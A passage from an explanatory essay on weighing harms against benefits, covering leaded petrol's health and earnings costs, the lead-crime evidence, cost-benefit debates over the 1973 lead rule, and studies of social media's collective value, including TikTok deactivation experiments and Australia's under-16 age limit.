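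**Unlimited use.** Unlimited growth in CFC production would have done far more harm than good. World-avoided studies are most useful for this verdict, and their weaknesses matter least here, because even a small fraction of the simulated damage would outweigh the advantage of CFCs over their substitutes. The verdict could change only if people had no other way to keep food cold, and by the early 1990s they had several.

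## Leaded fuel: tracing a harm that is small for each person and slow to appear

The skin cancers that CFCs caused are hard to pick out in medical records, but doctors can at least diagnose skin cancer. No doctor can tell that a child with an IQ of 100 would have had 103 without lead. In *Lead-Based Decorative Paints*, Leonardo Trasande, who studies the costs of pollution, points out that no parent would notice the loss of one IQ point, and estimates that it costs a child about 2% of lifetime earnings. If 100,000 children each lose a point, together they lose the lifetime earnings of about 2,000 people.

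To blame petrol for losses like these, researchers have to trace the lead from exhaust to air to blood. Lead in the blood does harm mainly by damaging children's brains, which affects how they do at school and what they later earn, and adults' arteries, which leads to heart disease and early death.

### From exhaust to blood

It is well established that lead from car exhaust got into people's blood. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025) report in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* that leaded petrol released more than nine million tonnes of lead. When drivers used it, the air in big cities contained over 1,000 nanograms of lead per cubic metre. The air in some big cities now contains as little as 10 to 50. Between 1976 and 1980, 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). The United States now recommends intervening at 3.5 µg/dL.

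The average blood lead level of American children aged one to five fell from 15.0 µg/dL in the late 1970s to 3.6 around 1990. This was mainly because of the removal of lead from petrol, but also because manufacturers were taking it out of paint.

The effect of the lead on people's health is harder to show, because other pollutants were falling too. From 1975, new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides out of the exhaust. Lead ruins a converter, so these cars had to run on unleaded petrol. As they replaced older cars, the amounts of lead, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides in the air fell together.

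### What happened when racing cars gave up lead

Motor racing helps separate the effects of lead from other influences. The United States banned leaded petrol on the roads in 1996 but exempted racing, and two large racing organisations, NASCAR and ARCA, kept using it until early 2007. Racing cars have no catalytic converters, and the races continued at the same tracks at about the same times of year. Hollingsworth and Rudik (2019), in *The social cost of leaded gasoline*, used the switch to unleaded fuel as a natural experiment, comparing counties that held races and neighbouring counties with those farther away, before and after 2007.

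They tested each link separately:

- **Air.** Every 100,000 miles of racing on leaded fuel raised airborne lead within 50 miles by about 14% over the following week. Unleaded races had no effect, and neither did IndyCar races, which draw similar crowds but had not used lead since the 1960s.
- **Blood.** While the races used leaded fuel, the share of tested children with more than 10 µg/dL was 17% higher in race counties and 6% higher in neighbouring ones, relative to other counties.
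- **Deaths.** After the switch, the death rate among people over 65 fell by 1.7% in race counties and 0.8% in neighbouring ones, relative to other counties. Deaths from ischaemic heart disease fell by 4% in race counties. Deaths from diabetes, which lead should not affect, did not change.

This is good evidence that lead from petrol kills some older people. The timing fits, the effects shrink with distance, and they appear in the causes of death that doctors would expect.

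The size of the effect is much less certain. Hollingsworth and Rudik attribute 32,000 early deaths to the races between 1999 and 2006, or about 4,000 a year. They count roughly four lost years of life per death and value each at $140,000, for a total of $2.2 billion a year. The races released about 2 million grams of lead a year, so each gram did about $1,100 of damage. The published version, *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality* (2021), gives the same figure.

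At that rate, 500 grams of lead cause one death. The nine million tonnes released by all the world's vehicles would have killed 18 billion people, more than twice as many as are alive today, so the rate cannot hold for every gram. A little extra lead may do far more harm when the air is already fairly clean, which Hollingsworth and Rudik think possible, or the estimate may be too high. Either way, multiplying $1,100 by the amount of lead that cars burned in 1970 would not give a reliable measure of the harm.

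### How errors multiply along the chain

Until recently, nobody had directly measured the effect of lead on American earnings. Analysts estimated how many IQ points a child loses for each microgram of lead, then multiplied by the earnings lost per point.

Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. Suppose a chain has four links, and each estimate could be double or half the true value. If all four errors are in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 16. If they are independent, some will cancel out, and the typical error is a factor of about 4 (2 to the power √4). A fifth link would raise the typical error to about 4.7.

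Hollingsworth and Rudik estimated what racing cost children. They assumed that a child in a race county had a 17% chance of having 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood instead of 9, an average increase of 0.17. At 0.513 IQ points per µg/dL, the average child lost 0.087 points, worth $1,789 at $20,568 a point. But they note that older studies estimated a loss of only 0.185 to 0.323 points per µg/dL, which would reduce the cost to between $650 and $1,130.

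The first step is even weaker, because it treats a 17% increase in the share of children with high blood lead as a 17% chance for each child. If the share was 3% without leaded races, a 17% increase would bring it to about 3.5%. Each child's chance of having high blood lead would rise by about half a percentage point, and the cost would be about $54. But this method leaves out every child whose blood lead rose without reaching 10, so $54 is probably too low.

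Estimates of the link between blood lead and IQ can be too high or too low. Poor families are more likely to live in old houses with lead paint or near busy roads, and their children do worse at school for other reasons too, so studies that don't allow for poverty overstate the harm. But a blood test mainly detects lead from the past month or so. It is a poor measure of exposure over a whole childhood, which tends to make the effect look smaller than it is.

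Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues, in *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning*, combined the observational studies and adjusted for some of these problems. They found that test scores fall by 0.12 standard deviations each time blood lead rises by a factor of about 2.7. On that estimate, the fall in American blood lead from 15.0 to 3.6 µg/dL raised scores by 0.17 standard deviations, which would be 2.6 points on an IQ scale. The older estimates that Hollingsworth and Rudik mention give 2.1 to 3.7 points for the same fall. If each point raises earnings by 2%, that range implies earnings about 4% to 7% higher.

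### Measuring earnings directly

Banzhaf and Banzhaf (2023), in *Impact of in utero airborne lead exposure on long-run adult socio-economic outcomes*, linked lead exposure directly to adult earnings, without going through IQ. They used confidential Social Security records to find where and when 280,000 American adults were born, and matched each of them to the average lead level in the air of their birth county during the nine months before birth. The adults were 30 to 44 when they reported their earnings.

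Banzhaf and Banzhaf looked at whether a county's air had more or less lead than its own long-term trend predicted, after allowing for nationwide changes. Comparing clean counties with dirty ones would have been misleading, because their residents differ in other ways.

They found that people earned 3.5% more if the air had contained 0.5 micrograms less lead per cubic metre, the average improvement between 1975 and 1985. The extra earnings are worth $21,400 over a lifetime, valued at birth. People exposed to more lead were also more likely to be disabled, to be out of work and to receive public assistance. With a discount rate of 3%, the gains since 1975 were worth $4.23 trillion in 2020.

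The result roughly matches the one from the IQ method, which is reassuring because the two rely on different data. But the study's comparison works only if nothing else that affects a child's prospects rose and fell with the lead, and heavy traffic also brings other pollutants. A similar study in Sweden found that less lead led to more people finishing school and fewer criminal convictions, but found no effect on earnings. Many Swedes finish university in their late twenties, so the people in the study may have been too young for an effect to show. For now, the evidence that lead reduced earnings is fairly good, but the 3.5% figure comes from only one study.

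### Why the global totals differ so much

Estimates of worldwide deaths from lead exposure range from under one million a year to more than five million. *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.90 million deaths in 2019, using the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project that compares causes of illness. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated 5.5 million for the same year and, according to MDedge's *lead exposure still global health burden*, put the cost of these deaths and of lost IQ at $6 trillion, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $9 trillion.

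| Estimate | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Deaths in 2019 | 0.90 million |
| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana | Deaths from heart and artery disease in 2019 | 5.5 million |
| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana | Earnings lost through lower IQ, children under 5 | $1.3 trillion |
| Chen and colleagues | Earnings lost through lower IQ, ages 0 to 19 | $3.4 trillion |

The death counts differ mainly because researchers disagree about how lead harms the heart. The 2019 Global Burden of Disease estimate counted heart disease that lead causes by raising blood pressure. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's model also includes damage that lead does in other ways, according to The Hospitalist. WYSO (2023) reports that Michael Brauer, who works on the Global Burden of Disease study, doubts the 5.5 million figure. But the study's preliminary estimate had by then risen to 1.57 million.

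The estimated harm to IQ depends on whether analysts count only intellectual disability or every lost point. If lead lowers the average IQ in a group of 100,000 children from 100 to 97, the number with an IQ below 70 rises from about 2,300 to 3,600, which adds 1,300 cases of disability. The group as a whole loses 300,000 points, nearly all of them among children whose IQ is still above 70. *Calculation of the disease burden associated with environmental chemical exposures* puts the cost of lead at $5 billion a year when only disability is counted and about $1 trillion when every lost point is, although a table in the same paper has a much higher figure for disability.

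Blood data are also missing for many countries, so researchers have to guess how lead levels vary within a population. Chen and colleagues estimate that North American children will lose 5.2% of their lifetime earnings, but the loss falls to 0.7% when they assume a different statistical distribution of blood lead. For Africa, where levels are higher, the same change makes hardly any difference (12.3% against 11.9%). Their global total ranges from $780 billion to $4.9 trillion.

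These figures cover lead from every source, including paint, cookware, spices and badly recycled batteries, so none of them is the toll of leaded petrol alone. They are also for a year when almost every country had stopped selling leaded petrol for cars. Some of the lead still came from petrol, because lead stays in soil for centuries and in bones for decades. In London, lead left over from petrol makes up 30% to 40% of the lead in the air. To judge leaded petrol, an analyst would need petrol's share of the harm in every year since the 1920s, which nobody has worked out for the whole world.

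### Lead and crime

Murder rates in the United States and several other rich countries rose and then fell in the late twentieth century, about two decades after lead emissions did the same. Some researchers have concluded that lead accounts for as much as 90% of the fall in violent crime. The idea is plausible because lead makes children more impulsive and aggressive. But any two curves that each rise and fall once will match well if someone shifts one by the right number of years, even if their causes are unrelated. In Europe, total crime did not follow the American pattern.

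Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies and found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals are more likely to publish some results than others. Suppose five small studies find effects of −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, which average 0.05. If nobody publishes the two negative results, a reader who averages the other three will get 0.15, three times as high, even if every study was honest and competent.

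One way to detect the bias is to check whether the effect shrinks in more precise studies, which are less likely to be far off by chance. It does shrink in the studies of lead and crime. Higney and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.01 when they gave precise estimates the most weight, and 0.17 when they weighted the studies more evenly. They also found an average of only 0.01 in the studies that used natural experiments or similar methods. Chen and colleagues report this comparison backwards, as though the natural experiments had found the larger effect.

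A post on the blog Jabberwocking objects that negative results would also be rare if lead caused a lot of crime. That is true, but a large effect would not explain why so many results lie just above zero and so few just below. The shrinking effect is more ambiguous, because studies that follow individuals tend to find smaller effects than studies of whole areas, so the kind of study may explain some of the difference.

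The estimates also changed between drafts. One draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does reducing lead exposure limit crime?* (2022), attributes 0% to 36% of the fall in American homicide to lead. The published range, given in Higney's thesis *Life Unleaded* (2023), is 7% to 28%. Lead probably caused some crime, but most of the fall must have other explanations. An assessment of leaded petrol should report the effect on crime as a separate range, and its verdict should not depend on that effect.

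### What drivers and pilots got from lead

The benefits of lead came from raising a fuel's octane, which measures how far an engine can compress the fuel before it ignites too early. Even a small amount of lead raises octane considerably. NASCAR's leaded fuel had an octane rating of 112, and the unleaded replacement had 98.

Higher compression gets more work out of the same fuel. In an ideal petrol engine, the share of heat that becomes work is:

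Efficiency = 1 − *r*^(−0.4)

Here *r* is the compression ratio. Raising it from 4, typical in the early 1920s, to 8, common by the late 1950s, increases efficiency from 43% to 57%. The same journey would then take about a quarter less fuel. Real engines gained less, and much of the extra octane came from better refining, so lead accounts for only part of the gain. Car makers also used much of the gain to build more powerful cars.

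Lead mattered more in aircraft. During the Second World War, British and American fighters ran on 100-octane leaded fuel, which let their engines produce much more power at take-off and in combat. If this helped the Allies win, it could count as an enormous benefit, but German aircraft used leaded fuel too, so both sides would have been weaker without it. The benefit in aircraft also doesn't justify putting lead in family cars.

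Ethanol was the best-known alternative. General Motors engineers already knew that alcohol prevented early ignition when the company discovered in 1921 that lead did too. Several European countries sold petrol blended with alcohol between the wars. A blend needed perhaps 10% to 20% alcohol, whereas a few grams of lead treated a gallon. Alcohol also contains less energy than petrol and can separate from it if water gets in. Lead was cheaper and easier to distribute, and General Motors could profit from patents on it.

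By a rough calculation, lead would have had to save American drivers about 65 cents a gallon in today's money to offset the earnings lost by Americans born in 1975. About 3.1 million were born that year. If each lost $21,400, as Banzhaf and Banzhaf's result implies, the total was $66 billion, and Americans burned about 100 billion gallons of petrol that year. If lead reduced fuel use by 5%, it saved drivers about 13 cents on a gallon costing $2.50. The 65 cents doesn't include heart disease or any harm after birth.

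On these numbers, leaded petrol did more harm than good to Americans in the 1970s, even compared with using lower-octane fuel. The comparison with ethanol in the 1920s is less certain. Sixty-five cents today is worth about 4 cents in 1925, when a gallon cost roughly 20 cents. If a gallon did as much harm then, ethanol was the better choice unless it raised the price by more than about a fifth. The harm was probably smaller because fewer people breathed the fumes, but the estimate leaves out deaths and childhood exposure, which would raise it.

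### Would cost-benefit analysis have kept the lead in?

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to start reducing lead in petrol. It did not analyse the costs and benefits, because nobody required it to. In 1985 it did so for removing the remaining lead, and found that the benefits exceeded the costs.

Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey argued in *Applying Cost-Benefit Analysis to Past Decisions* (2004) that a cost-benefit analysis in 1973 would have rejected the rule. The analysts of 1985 relied on data that existed only because the agency had acted in 1973. As refiners cut the lead in petrol, researchers could see how far the lead in people's blood fell. Without those data, the calculation would have left out most of the benefits. The paper made similar arguments about two other decisions and concluded that cost-benefit analysis would have got all three wrong.

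Carlin (2005), in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, replied in the magazine *Regulation*. Carlin, an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency, separates what analysts could have known when a decision was made from what they have learned since:

| Decision | With the data of the time | With what we know now |
|---|---|---|
| Damming the Grand Canyon, 1960s | Against the dams | Against the dams |
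| Limiting workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, 1974 | Possibly against the limit | Probably for the limit |
| Reducing lead in petrol, 1973 | Uncertain | For the reduction |

Carlin had a stake in the first case as a co-author of the analysis that found the dams were not worth building. Ackerman and colleagues objected that the analysis would have favoured the dams if it had used later, higher prices for nuclear power, the alternative source of electricity. Carlin replied that analysts in the 1960s had firm offers from nuclear suppliers and could not have known that prices would soar.

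Carlin argues that analysts of the lead rule in 1973 could have made reasonable assumptions where they had no data, or described the benefits in words. With today's data the rule would easily pass a cost-benefit test, because the first cuts in a pollutant usually cost less and achieve more than the last ones. Carlin adds that a bad result would not have stopped the rule anyway, since the Clean Air Act generally did not let the agency base its decisions on cost.

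Carlin is right that nobody can know the result of an analysis that was never done. Catalytic converters needed unleaded petrol to work, so an analyst in 1973 could also have counted a benefit that did not depend on lead's effects on people. This benefit would have supported selling unleaded petrol for new cars, but not removing lead from the fuel for old ones.

But an estimate of the harm based on "reasonable assumptions" in 1973 would probably have been far too low. In the 1960s, doctors considered blood lead below 60 µg/dL safe. American screening programmes between 1972 and 1975 found 11% of children above 40 µg/dL. An analyst who used 40 as the threshold would have counted about one child in nine as harmed, when later research suggests that nearly all of them were. The estimate would also have included hardly any heart disease.

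Ackerman and colleagues make a good case that an early analysis would have greatly understated the benefits, but they do not show that the total would have come out negative. Carlin shows that the method gives the right answer once good data exist, but that is little help to someone who has to decide before then. For very costly rules, Carlin suggests taking the cheaper steps first and waiting for better evidence before taking the most expensive ones. Lead regulation roughly followed this course. The cuts that began in the 1970s produced the blood data that the agency used in 1985 to justify removing most of the remaining lead.

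## Social media: measuring benefit when people cannot easily opt out alone

Few people disputed that leaded petrol was useful to drivers, and the argument was mostly about what the lead did to everyone else. With social media, it is unclear whether even the users benefit overall. They spend about two and a half hours a day on it, and most would want a good deal of money to give it up for a month, yet many of them would prefer it not to exist.

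Economists usually trust people's choices more than their complaints. Facebook is free, so the full amount a user would be willing to pay for it counts as consumer surplus. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to auction experiments in which the average American user wanted more than $1,000 a year to deactivate their account. It objects to critics who dismiss this evidence and assume that users don't know what is good for them.

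But those auctions measured how much one person would have to be paid to leave while everybody else stayed. At a concert where the whole audience is standing, nobody would sit down without being paid, because they would see only other people's backs. If everyone sat, they would all see just as well and be more comfortable. An economist who added up what each person would demand for sitting down alone would conclude that standing was worth a lot, even though it had made the whole audience worse off.

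Habit is another reason to doubt the sums people ask for to give up an app. Someone who opens it forty times a day without thinking may greatly overestimate how much they would miss it. Researchers can test this by getting people to stop using it for a while.

### Four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users through advertisements on the site before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked each user for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. About 61% named a price below $102. The researchers randomly chose some of this group, paid them $102 to deactivate, and compared them with the rest.

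Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent less time online overall, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news (0.19 standard deviations) and were less politically polarised (0.16). After the experiment, they continued to use Facebook less than the comparison group.

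In the same study, the median user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. The average was about $180 because a minority named very high prices. Multiplying $180 by 172 million American users gives an estimated consumer surplus of $31 billion for four weeks. Using the median instead would give $17 billion.

Allcott and colleagues had reasons to think $31 billion was too high. People who had spent four weeks away from Facebook asked for up to 14% less to stay away for another four, perhaps because they had found it easier to do without than they expected. Taking 14% off the total leaves about $27 billion. The improvement in well-being also suggests that the price people put on Facebook partly reflects habit. But these corrections are modest, and the economists still thought that Facebook produced large benefits for its users.

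The study can't show how the most attached users would have felt without Facebook, because anyone who wanted more than $102 to leave was not part of the experimental comparison. None of the corrections account for the fact that participants left a network that other people kept using.

### What students would pay to switch off TikTok

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues devised a way to ask people about leaving social media together. They recruited American college students online in July 2023, with a final sample of 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users.

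They began with the usual question of how much money users would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Each user chose repeatedly between keeping their account and deactivating it for a given amount, until the answers narrowed their price to a $20 range. A computer would draw the offer at random, and a student selected for the study would receive it if it was above their price. Asking for more than they needed could therefore only make them miss an offer they would have liked. On average, users wanted $55.

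Next, the students had to imagine that researchers had already asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate TikTok for money. With fewer of their friends on it, users wanted only $39 to give up their own account.

In the last step, one student, picked at random, would decide whether to turn TikTok off for all participating students at the university, including the chooser, or leave it on for all. The researchers would pay the others just enough to compensate them for losing it, so that the chooser could ignore their interests. Now 60% of users preferred the shutdown even with no payment. The average user would have paid $24 to bring it about, and non-users would have paid $65.

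| Average value of four weeks of TikTok | Whose value | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| $55 | Users | Having an account or not, while everyone else keeps theirs |
| $39 | Users | Having an account or not, after other participating students have been asked to leave |
| −$24 | Users | All participating students on TikTok, or none of them |
| −$43 | Users and non-users together | All participating students on TikTok, or none of them |

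The −$43 average depends on the share of non-users in the sample. Non-users made up almost half of the final sample but only a third of the students who started the survey, because many TikTok users declined to take part. If users were weighted at two thirds, the average would be about −$38.

Bursztyn and colleagues explain the change of sign with a little algebra. Write *u*(1, *X*) for the value of using TikTok when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) for the value of not using it. For a free service:

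Individual value = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

Collective value = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0)

Earlier studies of social media assumed that non-users neither gain nor lose when others join. Under that assumption, the two formulas give the same answer. If non-users become worse off as others join, the individual value is too high by exactly the amount non-users lose. Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap when someone's individual value is positive but their collective value is negative. Such a person has good reason to use the product but would be better off if nobody did.

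The published averages for users are enough to work out a typical student's position in all four situations, taking a campus without TikTok as zero:

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| Student doesn't use it | −$79 | $0 |

A student does better by using TikTok, whatever other students do. Using it is worth $55 more than staying out if the others use it, and $39 more if they don't. But when every student uses it, each ends up at −$24, whereas each would be at zero if nobody did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Users expect to lose $79 if they alone stay out, which is not far from the $65 loss that actual non-users reported.

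The $39 is also a sign that a voluntary pact to quit would be fragile, because the best position is to stay on TikTok after the others have left. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students might enjoy being among the few with access to the latest trends.

### How far to trust the TikTok figures

A second experiment, on Instagram, found results much closer to zero. The 235 users in the study wanted $47 to leave on their own and would have paid an average of $6 for everyone to leave. But the median user valued Instagram at $10 even when asked about everyone leaving, and only 46% preferred the shutdown. A few students with strong feelings could have made the average negative.

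Students may have answered the collective question out of dislike for technology companies or for other people staring at their phones. To check, the researchers put the same questions to users of map apps, which people can give up without losing their social life. The collective value of maps was lower than the individual value, so such dislike may explain some of the gap. But the collective value was still large and positive, and the gap was significantly smaller than for Instagram.

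The first step also could not measure strongly negative values, because anyone who wants to quit TikTok on their own can do so for free. To see how much this mattered, Bursztyn and colleagues assumed that every user who asked for no payment valued TikTok at −$210, the lowest value possible in the last step. The average individual value was still positive, at $38.

A harder problem is that only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to join a deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the apps more. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that this severely limits what they can say about students in general. They did ask the Instagram users who refused whether they would prefer a world without Instagram, and 39% said yes, compared with 57% of those who took part.

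The campus-wide shutdown never happened. It depended on recruiting two thirds of the students at a university, and the company that ran the survey had on average about 7% of undergraduates on its panel. Students asked about Instagram put the chance of reaching two thirds at 45%, which was far too optimistic but suggests they may have taken the question seriously. Those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly. Even so, the figures reflect only what students expected from a four-week shutdown during the summer holidays, which they had not experienced.

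When the researchers asked students directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, only 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. This result is harder to explain because it reverses the order of the two platforms in the paid experiment. The experiment concerned a campus and the question concerned the world, and a TikTok user may want classmates off the app but strangers to keep making videos. Still, this measure of collective value changes more with the wording than it should.

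*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary for policymakers, concludes that the trap strengthens the case for regulation, especially of features that make life worse for people without an account. A company can win users by improving its product or by making it more unpleasant to stay out, and sales figures look the same either way.

### When Facebook came to college

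Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other colleges in stages, so students at each college started using it at about the same time. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin treated this as a natural experiment. They used national surveys of student health to compare changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

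Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived at their colleges, about a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job. *The Political Economy of Social Media* (Campante, Durante and Tesei, 2023), a collection of research summaries, notes that students already prone to mental illness suffered most. Because the surveys covered everyone at a college, the estimate includes any harm to students who never joined. Facebook in 2005 had no smartphone app, though, and for most of the period it had no news feed either.

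The result fits the idea of a trap, but the deactivation experiment fits it less well. If users correctly expect to be miserable when they leave alone, the people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to leave should have felt worse, but they felt slightly better. Perhaps they cared about things that a well-being survey doesn't measure, such as keeping up with friends' news. Or perhaps people exaggerate how much they would miss. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the fear of being left out might come partly from misperception. If so, some users could escape the trap by trying a month away, and the −$79 in the table partly reflects a mistake about what life without TikTok is like.

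A much larger deactivation study, run with Facebook's owner Meta before the 2020 election, also found that leaving helped a little. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The improvement came mainly from people over 35 on Facebook and from women under 25 on Instagram. An effect of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, which is too little to notice in one person but could matter across a hundred million.

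### Effects on politics

Facebook can affect people who never use it, because they live under the government its users help elect. Allcott and colleagues' first experiment suggested that Facebook makes people both better informed and more polarised, and these effects are hard to weigh against each other. The 2020 study, with more than 35,000 participants, did not confirm the effect on polarisation. In its political results, published separately in 2024, the effects on polarisation and turnout were close to zero. People who left Facebook took less part in politics, but the drop was mainly in online participation.

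The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. In the autumn of 2020, Americans could hardly have avoided the election by closing one app, and polarisation may already have been too entrenched for six weeks to change it. Neither experiment could detect effects on the whole country, such as changes in what newspapers cover or which candidates run, because people who quit Facebook on their own are still exposed to them.

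Campante and colleagues collect studies of such wider effects, and the results are mixed. Levy changed which news outlets appeared in Facebook users' feeds and found that reading mostly news that matched their views made people dislike the other party more. He traced a substantial part of the slant in users' feeds to Facebook's algorithm. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya found that the spread of mobile internet around the world lowered trust in government, mainly where the traditional press was not free. In Europe it also helped populist parties. But Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz found that American counties where people took up Twitter early, for reasons unrelated to politics, voted slightly less for Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020.

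An analyst can't simply count all these effects as harms. If people in a censored country trust their government less because they have learned that officials steal, social media has helped them. Whether a populist party's gains are a harm depends on what one thinks of the party. People who first hoped social media would bring down autocrats, and those who later feared it would destroy democracy, assumed that its political effects would be either all good or all bad.

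### The dispute over teenagers

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in depression among teenagers since the early 2010s, particularly among girls. The timing fits, but as with lead and crime, two trends that rise together are weak evidence. Doctors also began screening more teenagers for depression in those years.

Sceptics reply that the link is tiny when researchers compare one teenager with another. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and did not find enough evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The link could also exist because unhappy teenagers go online more.

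Studies that follow the same children over time help a little with that last problem. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* used yearly surveys of a group of Australians from age 12 to 18. Those who spent more than two hours a day on social media had a higher risk of serious depressive symptoms and poor well-being a year later, and the extra risk was greatest at 12 and 13. This is some evidence for delaying first use, but it doesn't prove that social media caused the harm, because a child who is drifting away from friends may spend more time online months before symptoms appear in a survey. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports newer Australian research suggesting that parents and schools may matter as much as restrictions on access.

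Part of the disagreement is about whether the harm is individual or collective. Suppose social life at a school moves online, and children who never post lose as much as those who post all day. A survey comparing the two groups would find no difference, and social media would look harmless. Haidt makes this argument, and the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges gives it some support. But the effect in that study was 0.085 standard deviations, about the same size as the gain when people leave on their own. If the collective harm were large, the effect should have been much bigger. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different people in different decades.

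### Australia's age limit

The best test would be to take a whole generation of children off social media at once, and Australia has tried. Since 10 December 2025, the largest platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. Platforms shut off about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator.

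Most children who used social media before the law carried on. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys of children aged 10 to 15 just before the law and about three months after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who agree that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agree that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
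| Parents unaware that their child had used it in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being.

Independent researchers found even less change in use. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the law began. This is roughly double eSafety's figure because it covers older children and counts any use, including through borrowed or fake accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds,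 and rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover. If use would otherwise have risen among the younger groups too, the law reduced it by more than the before-and-after comparison suggests.

These results can't show whether social media harms children's well-being. The share of children with an account fell by about ten percentage points. If each child who lost an account had improved by 0.06 standard deviations, as adults did after leaving Facebook, the average for all children would have risen by 0.006 standard deviations, which is too small for a survey of about a thousand families to detect.

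A partly enforced ban might also do harm that a fully enforced one would not. In the TikTok example, the worst position is to be off the app while everyone else is on it, and children who obey a partly enforced ban could end up there. Some of the children surveyed said they felt less connected. But fewer children now think that those without social media are missing out, and the share of parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. If both numbers keep falling, staying off will become easier even for children the law never reaches.

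eSafety plans further surveys at twelve and twenty-four months, the second of them at the end of 2027. Its commissioner has said that the law's impact will be measured "over generations", according to Engadget's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*. That may be true, but it will be hard to show. Over a generation so much else will change that researchers will need a comparison with similar countries that set no age limit, and several governments are already preparing their own.

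### Who is better or worse off

The evidence indicates that TikTok in 2023 did more harm than good for the American students who took part, compared with four weeks in which fellow students were off TikTok but still had Instagram, YouTube and everything else on their phones. It doesn't settle whether Instagram did more harm than good. Neither result shows what those students would lose if all social media disappeared, because most of them used several platforms and could have moved to another.

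The TikTok result should not be applied to Facebook. The average TikTok user's valuation was $79 lower on the collective question than on the individual one. Facebook users' valuation of $180 for four weeks would fall to about $100 if it dropped by the same dollar amount, but to about −$80 if it changed in the same proportion. Nobody has asked a broad sample of adults the collective question, so the $31 billion is only an estimate of what Americans would demand for leaving one at a time.

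The evidence leans towards social media harming younger teenagers, especially those who are already vulnerable. The average effect is probably small, but researchers have hardly measured the part that comes from whole peer groups using it. Parents can reasonably act on this evidence, because a child who starts at 15 instead of 12 loses little of lasting value, and even less if classmates wait too.

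No one has yet established whether social media has done more good than harm for most of the world's users. The experiments discussed here that measured its monetary value to users all took place in the United States, where people have plenty of other ways to get news and reach one another. A month without Facebook means something different to a migrant construction worker who uses it to see his children.

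## Adding up gains and losses across people and years

Even if researchers knew how social media had affected every user, they would still have to weigh a father's contact with his children against a teenager's depression. Analysts usually convert each effect into money, give less weight to later effects, and add up the results across everyone. Each step involves a choice that can turn a positive total into a negative one, even when nobody disputes the facts.

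### What a death counts for

The value of a statistical life is the money value analysts give to preventing one expected death, inferred from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* gives the example of people who would each pay $10, on average, to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Among 100,000 such people, this would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay $1 million, which is the value of a statistical life. Much of the evidence comes from the extra pay workers require to take a riskier job.

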